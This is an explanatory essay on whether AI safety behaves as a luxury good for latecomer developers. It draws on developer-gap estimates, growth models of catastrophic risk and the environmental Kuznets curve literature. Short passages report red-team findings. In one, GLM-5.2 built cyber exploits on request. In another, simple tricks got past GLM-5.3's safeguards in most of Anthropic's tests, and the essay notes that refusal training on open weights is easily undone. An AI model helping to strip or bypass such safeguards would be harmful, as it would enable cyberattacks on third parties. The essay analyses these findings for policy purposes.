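# Is AI safety a luxury good that latecomer developers will skip?

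## What would it mean for AI safety to be a luxury good?

In economics, a luxury good is one on which people spend a growing share of their income as they get richer, such as foreign holidays. Some economists think safety is another, since a society puts up with dangerous factories and dirty air while it is poor and needs the output, then pays to get rid of them as it gets richer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) extends the idea that "safety is a luxury" to the risk that new technology ends civilisation.

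In AI, the frontier means the most capable models and the developers that make them, which in 2026 are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Latecomers are developers whose best model trails the frontier and is catching up, whether they work in Hangzhou, Seattle or Paris. If AI safety is a luxury good, latecomers may release cheap models with few protections while they catch up, and add the protections once they are established. But latecomers also arrive after others have worked out how to test a model and train it to refuse dangerous requests, and copying is usually cheaper than inventing. They might therefore leapfrog, adopting safer practices at an earlier stage of growth than the pioneers did.

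### Normal goods and luxuries

The income elasticity of demand for a good is the percentage change in what someone spends on it, at constant prices, divided by the percentage change in their income. If the elasticity is above zero, people buy more of the good as they get richer, and economists call the good normal. If the elasticity is above 1, spending on the good grows faster than income, and the good is also a luxury.

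Take a developer with revenue of $100 million that spends $4 million of it on safety. Its revenue then doubles to $200 million.

| New safety spending | Change in spending | Share of revenue | Elasticity | Kind of good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million | up by half | falls from 4% to 3% | 0.5 | normal, not a luxury |
| $8 million | doubles | stays at 4% | 1 | normal, on the boundary |
| $12 million | triples | rises from 4% to 6% | 2 | normal and a luxury |

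(For changes this large economists often use logarithms, which give 0.58, 1 and 1.58 and sort the cases in the same way.)

The richer developer spends more on safety in every row, so the worry that poorer developers do less only requires safety to be a normal good. The luxury claim is stronger. If it holds across developers, a latecomer with a tenth of a leader's revenue spends less than a tenth as much on safety. It may not hold everywhere, because a test for dangerous biological knowledge costs a small company about what it costs a large one, and such fixed costs push the elasticity below 1.

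Neither claim guarantees that harm falls as a developer grows. Spending on safety can triple while the models become ten times as dangerous.

### What counts as safety

A safeguard is anything a developer does to reduce harm from a model. Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before release, or train it to refuse harmful requests. They can also filter its inputs and outputs, watch for abuse, and limit who has access. Disclosure is a safeguard too, because publishing test results lets outsiders check them and prepare.

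These activities have no common unit of measurement, and few developers publish what they spend on them, so most of the evidence concerns their results. Those results can be mixed, even for one model. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most openly malicious requests about cyberattacks but none of ten tasks that asked it to build working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw.

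GLM-5.2 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter its trained parameters. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that monitoring, filtering and banning users all require control over access. A developer permanently gives up that control when it publishes the weights. Refusal training survives publication, but people who have the weights can often undo it easily. These limits apply however rich the developer is, so missing filters on an open-weight model are weak evidence of whether its maker could afford them.

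### From countries to developers

The pollution analogy comes from the environmental Kuznets curve (EKC), the claim that pollution first rises and then falls as income per head grows. The income at which pollution peaks is called the turning point. The curve is named after Simon Kuznets, an economist who had suggested that inequality follows the same pattern. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe an "existential risk Kuznets curve" and trace its logic to growth models by Stokey (1998) and by Brock and Taylor (2005), in which environmental damage rises and then falls with development. Economists disagree about how closely real pollution follows the curve.

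In the AI version of the curve, a developer replaces the country, the developer's revenue or its models' capability replaces income per head, and the risk that its models impose on other people replaces pollution. The turning point is the revenue or capability at which that risk starts to fall.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model fits AI companies poorly in one respect. In the model, a single planner chooses for a whole civilisation and loses everything if catastrophe comes. A company decides only for itself, and much of the damage from, say, a cyberattack carried out with its AI model would fall on people who had no part in the decision. Getting richer gives the company more means to protect those people, but doesn't obviously give it a motive to do so. Countries are somewhere in between, since their citizens bear much of the harm, such as air pollution, that their country causes, and some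 of them can vote about it.

"Income" is also ambiguous once the actor is a company, and each reading leads to a different forecast.

Suppose "income" means the developer's own revenue. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. If safety is a luxury good in this sense, we would expect Z.ai to do little about safety now and much more within a few years. We would also expect Amazon, an enormous company but a latecomer to AI, to already protect its models about as well as the leaders do.

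Safety could instead be a luxury good for users, a feature that wealthier customers pay for, like airbags. In that case, a developer will build it into what it sells to banks and leave it out of what it gives away, regardless of its own finances. Latecomers compete partly on price. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. If the buyers who switch to save money are also the ones who care least about safeguards, the cheap end of the market could stay unsafe however rich its suppliers become.

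If income means national wealth, the pressure to invest in safety comes from law and public opinion. Leading and latecomer developers in the same country should then have similar safety practices, and a single company's growth should have little effect on its own.

Capability measures how far a developer has come, but it is a poor guide to what the developer can afford. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model the two are tied together, because the level of technology sets the most that people can consume, but for companies they often differ. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, had overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Z.ai is therefore close to the frontier by capability, though poor by revenue. It can probably raise money that it does not yet earn, since investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion at its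 stock-market listing in January.

### How far behind are the latecomers?

CAISI estimated that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about 8 months behind the frontier in April 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) found that another Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about 3 months behind in early December, and Amazon's Ergo about 6. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026, gives that estimate for cyberattack skills alone. The table compares these with other estimates.

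| Latecomer's model | Gap | What the estimate rests on | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 months | broad set of tests, some not public | CAISI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 months | DeepSeek's own selection of tests | DeepSeek's data, via CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 6 months | broad set of tests | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 4 months | short cyber tasks | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | long simulated cyberattacks | AISI |
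| GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | 6–7 months | cyber index | Barry |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 93 days | general index | Raschka |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days | general index | Raschka |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. CAISI assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together to put every model on one scale, then measures the gap as the time since a leading US model had the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are more than ten times DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

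That difference doesn't show up on some tests, such as a set of competition mathematics problems on which DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test built by CAISI in which a model must rewrite a program in another language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Private tests matter because developers can train on public ones, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that uses 17 benchmarks, puts open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

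The gap also depends on which skill is tested. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a similar 4.4 months, measured by the length of task that a model can complete. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, puts the gap at about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. AISI's two figures for GLM-5.2 show that the gap can also vary within one field. The larger figure comes from simulated attacks such as a 32-step break-in to a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this figure the weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations.

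The measured gap also depends on the start and end dates chosen. Raschka counts the days since a closed model on public sale first reached the latecomer's score. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, he gets 64 days counting to 4 November, when Moonshot published the weights, and 93 days counting to 3 December, although the model had not changed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, which would cut the gap to 52 days. Leaders may also have had equally able models in private before selling them, which would make the true gap longer.

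These figures also go out of date. CAISI found that the best open-weight score on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits, rose from 21% with GLM-5.2 in June 2026 to 32% with Kimi K3 in July. Old tests also stop being useful for distinguishing between models, so SemiAnalysis, a research firm, splits its comparison into eras, each with the benchmarks that defined the frontier at the time.

Private tests and tests of dangerous skills matter most for a question about safeguards, and they suggest a gap of roughly four to eight months. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro fits that range. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it matches an Anthropic model from June, about four months older, in simulated cyberattacks.

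Nearly all of these estimates concern open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but Epoch AI's data show that being open-weight or Chinese is not the same as being late. Meta's Muse Spark is American and closed, and at its release in April 2026 it scored 155 on Epoch's index, when the best model on sale scored about 158. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus is Chinese and available only through Alibaba's own service. In August 2025, OpenAI, a frontier developer, released both an open-weight model that scored 141 and the closed GPT-5, which scored 150. Ergo is an open-weight American model from a very rich company.

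### Comparing developers at the same stage

Because latecomers trail the leaders by some months, a fair comparison is a same-stage one, which sets what a latecomer does beside what the leaders did when their models were equally capable. In the same way, a newly industrialising country's pollution is better compared with Britain's when Britain was equally poor than with Britain's today. On CAISI's estimate, DeepSeek's conduct with V4 Pro in April 2026 should be compared with OpenAI's conduct with GPT-5 in August 2025. Comparing it with OpenAI's conduct with GPT-5.5 confuses being late with having a less dangerous product.

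Anthropic has supplied one such comparison, though it competes with the company it criticises. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that can each build complete cyber exploits without human help. Anthropic gave its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected defenders of important software. About five months later, Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 for anyone to download, and in Anthropic's simulated tests simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. So the latecomer did less to prevent misuse at a similar stage. But Z.ai is late, earns little, publishes weights and is Chinese, and we can't tell from one case which of these four made the difference.

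This method has weaknesses. Its result depends on the estimate of the gap. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro matches GPT-5.4, from March 2026, so it should be compared with OpenAI's practice that spring. Models also develop unevenly. GLM-5.2 matches GPT-5.2 overall but matches the newer Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, so its cyber safeguards should be compared with those of Opus 4.6. Finally, a latecomer reaches each stage later and can use the methods the leaders have published, so equalling what they did at that stage is a fairly low standard.

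### Three claims to test

The luxury-good idea, applied to AI developers, comes down to three claims:

1. Safety effort rises with a developer's resources.
2. Latecomers do less about safety than the leaders did at the same stage.
3. Latecomers do more as they catch up.

Safety effort might rise with a developer's resources, and latecomers might do less than the leaders did at the same stage, but either could be true without the other. Even if effort rises with resources, latecomers could match the leaders' earlier practice because borrowed methods make safety cheaper for them, which would be leapfrogging. Latecomers might also do less for reasons unrelated to money, such as a business built on publishing weights, in which case growth alone would not fix the problem.

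Comparing Amazon with Z.ai would help test the claim about resources, because both publish weights and trail by about half a year, but Amazon is vastly richer. If Amazon's Ergo is no better protected than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, revenue is probably not what matters most. If Ergo is much better protected, the cause could be revenue or it could be American law and customers, so the comparison would also need a rich Chinese developer. Safety is a luxury good, rather than a normal good, only if developers spend a larger share of their resources on it as they get richer.

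Testing the claim that latecomers catch up as they grow also requires attention to dates. If leaders and latecomers all tighten their safeguards in the months after a new law or a serious incident, the latecomers' improvement is due more to that event than to their own growth. Evidence for a turning point would be latecomers that reach the same capability or revenue in different years and each start to strengthen their safeguards when they reach it.

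## Why would richer actors buy more safety?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner build a mathematical model in which safety is a luxury. A single planner, acting for the whole world, decides how much consumption to give up to lower the risk of a catastrophe that ends civilisation. While the world is poor, the planner gives up nothing and the risk rises. As the world gets richer, the planner gives up more and more, and under certain conditions the risk falls.

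### The planner's choice

The level of technology, A, is the most that people could consume. The planner chooses the share x that they do consume, so consumption is C = Ax. The planner gives up the remaining share, 1 − x, for safety. Some of it is direct spending, such as on detecting pandemics, and some is output that the world loses because the planner bans a dangerous process.

The hazard rate δ is the chance of catastrophe per year:

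δ = δ̄·A^α·x^β

Here δ̄ sets the overall scale, α controls how fast risk grows with technology, and β controls how fast risk falls when the planner cuts x. If α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the risk, and halving x cuts it to a quarter. The model requires β to be larger than α, so a society can always make itself safer by holding consumption steady and putting all its growth into safety.

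Two more quantities describe what the planner wants. The curvature γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If γ = 1, someone twice as rich gets half as much benefit from an extra dollar, and if γ = 2, a quarter as much. The value of the future, v, is the total wellbeing people can expect if civilisation survives, with later years counting for less. The planner can discount them at any rate, so the argument doesn't depend on unusual concern for distant generations.

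A small percentage cut in x costs people some consumption and lowers the risk of losing v. The planner keeps cutting until the two effects balance, which happens when

C^(1−γ) = β·δ·v

When technology is primitive, the left side is larger even at x = 1. People are poor, so they value extra consumption highly. There is also little danger to remove, and the future they would be protecting is also poor. The planner therefore leaves x at 1, and risk grows with technology. Eventually the two sides become equal, and from then on the planner cuts x.

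Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with technology growing at 2% a year and γ = 1.5. If the simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, the hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050. The chance of surviving forever from today is about 65%. But they chose some of the parameters to put the peak near that date, for clarity of illustration, so the simulation shows that such a curve is possible, not when the peak will come.

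The planner's sudden switch from no safety spending to some also comes from the particular formula. In another version, where the first safety measures are extremely effective, x falls from the start while risk is still rising. So a developer that spends something on safety while its models grow more dangerous could still be on the rising part of the curve.

### A worked example

The equations are easier to follow if v stays constant. Once the planner has started to cut x, they then give

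x ∝ A^(−(γ+α−1)/(β+γ−1))

δ ∝ A^((β−α)(1−γ)/(β+γ−1))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2, the exponents are −2/3 for x and −1/3 for risk. Suppose the planner has just reached the point where cutting x becomes worthwhile, and technology then improves eightfold. The planner cuts x to a quarter, so people consume twice as much as before (8 × 1/4). Risk halves, because 8 × (1/4)² = 1/2.

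The table repeats the calculation for other values of γ.

| γ | x after the eightfold rise | Share of potential consumption given up | Consumption | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 50% | 4 times as high | doubles |
| 1 | 0.35 | 65% | 2.8 times as high | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.25 | 75% | 2 times as high | halves |
| 3 | 0.21 | 79% | 1.7 times as high | falls by about two-thirds |

Safety is a luxury good in every row, since the share spent on it rises from zero to at least half. But risk falls only when γ is above 1. At γ = 0.5, the planner gives up half of the world's potential consumption and risk still doubles.

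Holding v constant is a simplification that matters most when γ is 1 or less. In the full solution, v grows as the future gets richer, which makes the planner more careful. At γ = 1, risk then falls only in proportion to 1/t, where t is time. When γ is below 1, risk settles at a constant level above zero. In both cases the yearly risks add up without limit, so a catastrophe eventually happens. When γ is above 1, v approaches a ceiling, so the example with constant v gives the right long-run behaviour. Risk shrinks exponentially, and civilisation has a chance of lasting.

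### What a life is worth to richer people

The idea that wealth shifts people's priorities towards safety predates this model. The hazard formula closely follows the one in Stokey's 1998 pollution model, where damage also drops sharply once action becomes worthwhile. *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*, by Robert Hall and Charles Jones (2007), applies the same logic to medicine. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) treats growing health spending, which higher prices don't fully explain, as a sign that societies "pivot to safety" as they get richer. Health spending is suggestive, but it is weaker evidence about what people will pay to protect strangers, because people who buy health care mostly protect themselves and their families.

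Economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL) to measure what safety is worth to people. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the VSL is $10 million. US government agencies use a figure of about that size.

In the planner's problem, the VSL equals v·C^γ, the value of the future divided by the value of an extra dollar today. If we put this into the condition for the best choice of x, it becomes

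δ = C / (β·VSL)

So risk falls as people get richer only if the VSL grows faster than their consumption, that is, if its income elasticity is above 1. In the worked example with γ = 2, the VSL quadruples when consumption doubles, so risk halves.

Economists have estimated this elasticity, often from the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, and their results fall on both sides of 1. The condition the whole curve depends on is therefore unsettled even for ordinary risks of death. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume γ is above 1, citing work on how people save, invest and choose their working hours, which is indirect evidence of how much people will pay to stay alive.

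Jones's own results also depend heavily on γ. *Life and Growth* (2016) showed that as people get richer and life becomes more valuable relative to consumption, it may be best to slow or even stop the development of risky technologies. *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) applied this to AI, supposing that it would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. With γ = 1, people should accept a risk of about one in three. With γ at 2 or more, the acceptable risk drops to about 2% or less, though larger risks can again be worth taking if AI also helps people live longer.

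A more practical question is how much to spend on making AI safer, given that someone will build it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a formula for the best share of GDP, s:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when people spend 1% more on reducing it, and Jones cautiously assumes 0.01. He puts the risk at 1%. He values a life at $10 million, which is worth about 180 years of an average American's consumption. Multiplying 0.01, 1% and 180 gives 1.8%, so the US should spend close to 2% of GDP on reducing the risk.

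The luxury effect comes from the last term. If γ = 2 and future wellbeing is held fixed, people who become twice as rich value their lives at twice as many years of consumption, so the best share to spend on safety roughly doubles.

Jones also solves a fuller version in which the effectiveness of spending changes as spending rises. In his central case, the best amount to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the average is 8.1%, but in a third of them the best amount is zero because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. So a rich and perfectly rational society might still spend nothing on safety.

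### Objections to the planner

In an early draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, risk came from consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that the dangers people worry about most, such as engineered pandemics and rogue AI, come from technology. In the current version, risk depends directly on the level of technology, which meets his objection.

Thorstad also doubted that more resources always buy more safety. Extra workers can't stop an asteroid with today's technology, and the technology to deflect one could also be used to aim one at Earth. The model avoids this problem by assuming that β exceeds α. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without this condition a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero.

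Some risk may also come from introducing a new technology rather than from continuing to have it. In Jones's 2016 "Russian roulette" model, each advance is a separate gamble, and going faster only brings the gambles forward. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that faster growth has an ambiguous effect on this kind of risk. The latest version of their paper, from December 2025, still concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high, because growth also speeds up protective technologies and makes people more willing to pay for safety. If that reasoning applied to AI companies, a latecomer that caught up quickly would spend less time in its most dangerous phase.

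Growth may also be too slow to help. At 2% a year, the eightfold rise in the worked example takes about a century. When Aschenbrenner shared his early draft in a forum post, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (leopold, 2019), a commenter asked why its graphs covered centuries when the debate about AI concerned the next 20 to 100 years. Another agreed that if advanced AI arrives within 50 to 100 years, the long-run benefits of growth may never come. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, likewise warn that efforts to reduce the risk may come too late. Companies can grow much faster than economies, though. If Z.ai's revenue keeps doubling every year, it will rise eightfold in three years.

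The most damaging criticism concerns the planner. A commenter under the same post quoted the researcher Carl Shulman, who wrote that treating risk policy as one collective decision is "assuming away approximately all of the problem." Shulman argued that if the world chose like this, it would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared well enough after SARS to stop Covid-19. Even the largest country is a small part of the world, so it gets only a fraction of the benefit when it makes everyone safer. Countries may also accept a risk of global disaster because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. Growiec and Prettner also say that a lack of coordination could prevent the curve.

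Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that their conclusion about policy holds only to the extent that governments weigh consumption against safety sensibly, or eventually will. They add that slowing technology would reduce risk only if the policy failure were both severe and lasting. This reasonably defends their claim about growth, but it does not refute Shulman's point, since he thinks the failure is both.

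Actual spending supports Shulman. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the world spent about $100 million on reducing existential risk in 2020. That is about 0.00014% of world consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who cite the estimate, think the true figure is much higher and see it as part of a long rise, because nobody spent anything three centuries ago. But even a thousand times as much would be well short of the 1% of GDP that Jones finds justified for AI alone in most of his simulations.

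Cheap ways to reduce risk also seem to be going unused. Shulman and Elliott Thornley estimate that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over a decade would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85% to 1.75% or less. A planner would already have funded this, since by Trammell and Aschenbrenner's arithmetic it would reduce the risk by about 5% for less than a thousandth of world consumption.

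### From a planner to a company

Unlike the planner, an AI developer bears only part of the harm, is one firm among many, and has competitors. The same equations show how much each difference matters.

Suppose a developer would bear only 1/64 of the harm its technology might do. This replaces v with v/64 in the condition for the best x. With α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2 as before, the developer doesn't begin to cut x until its technology is eight times as advanced as it was when the planner began. By then the planner has cut x to a quarter and halved the risk, while the developer's risk has grown eightfold, to 16 times what the planner would allow. From then on, both risks fall at the same rate, so the developer's stays 16 times as high.

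In this calculation, growth eventually makes the developer safer, though late and from a much worse position. That result relies on γ = 2, which is hard to justify for a company. People get less out of their second car than their first, but shareholders who own small pieces of many companies gain about as much from one company's thousandth million in profit as from its first, which puts γ close to zero. With γ = 0, α = 1 and a constant v, the developer spends the same share on safety however large it becomes, and risk grows in step with its technology. If v rises with profits, the developer has more to lose, but in the full solution risk still levels off rather than falling.

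When a start-up is short of cash, a few million dollars can decide whether it survives, so money is worth much more to it than it will be once its funding is secure. Safety spending could therefore rise quickly at first, but this gives no reason for the share spent on safety to keep rising after the company is secure. The luxury effect might show up between a struggling start-up and an established firm but not between Amazon and a company half its size.

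The value of the future is also different for a company. Investors valued Z.ai at about 600 times its 2025 revenue, so it has a lot to lose from a ruinous accident. In the model, a large value of the future, v, makes even a poor actor careful. But a young company might fail for other reasons, which makes its future worth less today. If that risk raises its discount rate from 2% to 20% a year, v is a tenth as large in the long run, and with the same parameters the company accepts more than four times as much risk. Owners also can't lose more than their stake. An accident that did a trillion dollars of damage would cost Z.ai's shareholders at most the $65 billion the company was worth in July.

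A latecomer's technology may also advance faster than its income, as Z.ai's has. Suppose two developers' models have both become eight times as dangerous, with α = 1, β = 2 and γ = 2 as before. The leader's potential income has also grown eightfold, while the latecomer's hasn't changed.

| Developer | Growth in danger | Growth in potential income | Share given up for safety | Risk compared with the start |
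|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 8 times | 8 times | 75% | half |
| Latecomer | 8 times | none | 50% | double |

The latecomer is four times as risky as the leader with equally dangerous technology. The luxury-good idea predicts such a gap when developers are compared at the same stage, provided that safety costs both the same proportion of their potential income. If the latecomer can copy safeguards cheaply, the gap shrinks and could reverse. The example also gives both developers the same v and sets γ on the high side. With γ = 1, the two would choose the same level of risk despite the leader's extra income.

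The planner also has no rivals, whereas a developer that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. Extra income can ease the pressure to release early, but a developer can equally spend it on trying to develop models faster than its rivals.

Jones reaches a similar view of AI companies. He writes that there are "clearly huge externalities" to what AI labs do, meaning that much of the harm falls on people outside the labs, and that without intervention the outcome is almost certainly inefficient. One remedy he raises is a tax on the chips that AI runs on to fund safety research. The amount of safety research would then depend on how much tax governments are willing to impose, regardless of how rich individual developers are.

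## Does pollution really rise and then fall with income?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner derive their curve for catastrophic risk from theory, and there is no record of past catastrophes to check it against. Economists do have a long record of pollution, and they have spent 35 years estimating how it changes as countries get richer. Their early results showed a rise and then a fall much more clearly than the later ones do.

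### The first estimates

The environmental Kuznets curve came out of an argument about trade. Environmentalists opposed the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) partly because they expected it to speed up Mexico's growth and so damage its environment. In 1991 the economists Gene Grossman and Alan Krueger argued that growth would improve the environment instead. They compared readings from air-pollution monitors in cities around the world with each country's income per head. Sulphur dioxide and smoke peaked at incomes of about $4,000 to $5,000, while suspended particles fell even at low incomes. As Stern (2015) recounts in *The environmental Kuznets curve after 25 years*, those peaks were at roughly Mexico's income at the time, so further growth ought to have made Mexican cities cleaner.

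In *Economic Growth and the Environment*, Grossman and Krueger (1994) extended their analysis to river pollution, including heavy metals. They found that most indicators got worse and then better as income rose, usually starting to improve before income reached $8,000 per head.

In *Economic growth and environmental quality*, written for the World Bank, Shafik and Bandyopadhyay (1992) studied a wider set of problems and found less uniform results. Local air pollution peaked at incomes of $3,000 to $4,000. But as income rose, unsafe water and poor sanitation became steadily rarer, while rivers got dirtier and municipal waste and carbon dioxide per head kept rising. Deforestation showed no relation to income.

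The World Bank still drew an optimistic lesson in its 1992 World Development Report: "As incomes rise, the demand for improvements in environmental quality will increase." Wilfred Beckerman, another economist, wrote that year that the best and probably the only way for most countries to get a decent environment was "to become rich".

These studies mostly measured concentrations, or how much of a pollutant is in the air or water at one place. Selden and Song (1994), in *Environmental Quality and Development*, looked instead at emissions, the total a country puts out. All four of their air pollutants followed the curve, but peaked at higher incomes. In 1990 dollars, carbon monoxide peaked at an income of $7,114, sulphur dioxide at $10,391, suspended particles at $12,275 and nitrogen oxides at $13,383.

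Part of the difference comes from where people and factories are. Early in a country's development they crowd into a few cities, and later they spread out. City air can therefore get cleaner while the country as a whole emits more.

Even if the curve is real, global pollution might not fall for a long time. Some early estimates put the turning point close to the world's average income, but a minority of rich people pull that average up, so most people were still below the turning point. Selden and Song found that all four pollutants they studied followed the curve, but they still forecast that global emissions of these pollutants would keep growing rapidly for several decades.

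### Fitting the curve

Most later studies estimate some version of one equation. If E is pollution per head and Y is income per head,

ln E = a + b·ln Y + c·(ln Y)²

where ln is the natural logarithm. Using logarithms also stops the equation from predicting negative pollution. The curve has a hump if b is positive and c is negative.

The income elasticity of pollution is b + 2c·ln Y. It shrinks as income grows and reaches zero at the turning point:

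Y* = exp(−b/2c)

Suppose b = 8 and c = −0.45. Then −b/(2c) is 8.89, and the turning point is e^8.89, or about $7,250. At an income of $2,000 per head, 1% more income brings about 1.2% more pollution, while at $20,000 it brings about 0.9% less. Pollution at $14,500, twice the turning point, is 19% below its peak.

Small changes in c move the turning point a long way, because the formula is exponential. This table keeps b at 8.

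| c | Turning point |
|---|---|
| −0.50 | $2,980 |
| −0.45 | $7,250 |
| −0.40 | $22,000 |
| −0.35 | $91,900 |

(In a real study b would usually shift along with c and offset some of this.)

The equation will also produce a turning point for any negative c, even if pollution keeps rising in rich countries, only more slowly. Chow and Jie (2014) estimated a negative c for carbon dioxide, with high precision, and reported this as conclusive evidence of a curve. Stern points out that their average turning point was $378,000 per head. No country is that rich, so their estimates imply that emissions rise with income in every real country.

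Researchers normally let a vary by country and by year. The country terms account for lasting differences, such as large coal deposits, and the year terms account for changes that affect every country at once. But b and c are the same for everyone, so researchers are assuming that poor countries will respond to growth as rich ones did at the same income. Stern (2003) warned in *The Environmental Kuznets Curve* that estimates from developed countries alone may be a poor guide to what developing countries will do.

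### Why would pollution fall?

Economists split the effect of growth on pollution into three parts. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from a change in what the country produces, such as less steel and more software. The technique effect comes from making the same things more cleanly, by using less fuel, switching to a cleaner fuel or fitting filters.

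If an economy doubles in size, the scale effect doubles its pollution. Suppose a shift towards services then cuts pollution per dollar of output by 10%, and cleaner techniques halve what remains. Total pollution is 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9 times its old level, so it falls by 10%. Without the cleaner techniques it would have risen by 80%.

The real figures seem to be similarly lopsided. According to Stern, studies that break emissions down this way find that changes of technique, especially those aimed specifically at cutting emissions, account for most of the reduction. Shifts between industries matter in some countries at some times but are less important on average. So countries have cut pollution mostly through changes such as fitting filters or switching fuels, rather than by moving into cleaner kinds of work.

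*Are Environmental Kuznets Curves Misleading Us?* gives the luxury-good account as one of the two dominant explanations for the environmental Kuznets curve, in which pollution rises and then falls as income grows.

Economists have worked out when this reasoning, which is also the planner's, produces a curve. Pasten and Figueroa (2012) show that in a simple model pollution rises with growth if

1/σ > γ

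γ is again the curvature (how quickly extra consumption loses its value), and σ measures how easily producers can replace pollution with other inputs, such as labour or equipment. With γ = 2, pollution falls as the economy grows if σ is above 0.5 and rises if σ is below 0.5.

If how easily pollution can be replaced and how quickly people lose interest in extra consumption don't change as income grows, pollution either always rises or always falls. For pollution to rise and then fall in such a model, one of the two has to increase with income. Nancy Stokey's 1998 model produces this pattern differently, because countries in it adopt no environmental policy until they reach a threshold income. Stern objects that real developing countries do adopt such policies.

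Demand is also not enough by itself. A rich family can buy an air purifier, but cleaning a city's air takes a government that will restrict other people's cars and factories.

### Correcting the data

*Reexamining the Empirical Evidence for an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (Harbaugh, Levinson and Wilson, 2002) returns to the monitoring data behind the first curves. The agencies that kept the data had since corrected old readings, filled gaps and added ten more years, and the paper describes how these changes affected the results.

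The corrections were large. For 485 sulphur dioxide readings matched between the old and new versions of the data, the correlation was only about 0.75. In the old smoke data, 76 of the 488 entries were duplicates.

They first reproduced Grossman and Krueger's result for sulphur dioxide exactly, then changed one thing at a time. The original equation included a cubic term, so pollution could fall to a trough, rise to a peak and fall again as income grew.

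| Data and method | Peak | Trough |
|---|---|---|
| Original data | $4,000 | $13,534 |
| Corrected data, same cities and years | $13,741 | $7,145 |
| Corrected data, all cities and years | $20,081 | $9,142 |
| As above, with trade, democracy, investment and other factors added | $39,700 | $5,650 |
| Countries above $8,000 only | none | none |

With the original data, pollution rises to a peak at an income of $4,000 and then falls for most of the range. With the corrected data for the same cities and years, it falls at first and starts to rise at about $7,000, close to where the original curve falls fastest. The corrected curve peaks at $39,700, but that estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error of $49,300. Harbaugh and colleagues found that the margin of error around the whole curve was wide enough to fit pollution that always rises, always falls, or does one and then the other.

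The result also depended on which countries were included. Without the United States and Canada, sulphur dioxide fell steadily as income rose. In those two countries alone, it rose steadily with income after adjusting for a general decline over time.

Smoke still rose and then fell with income in the corrected data, peaking at about $6,000, although the peak moved a lot when they changed the equation. They concluded that the data could not show whether growth helps or harms the environment, perhaps because the monitors were too few and too inaccurate to reveal a curve that did exist.

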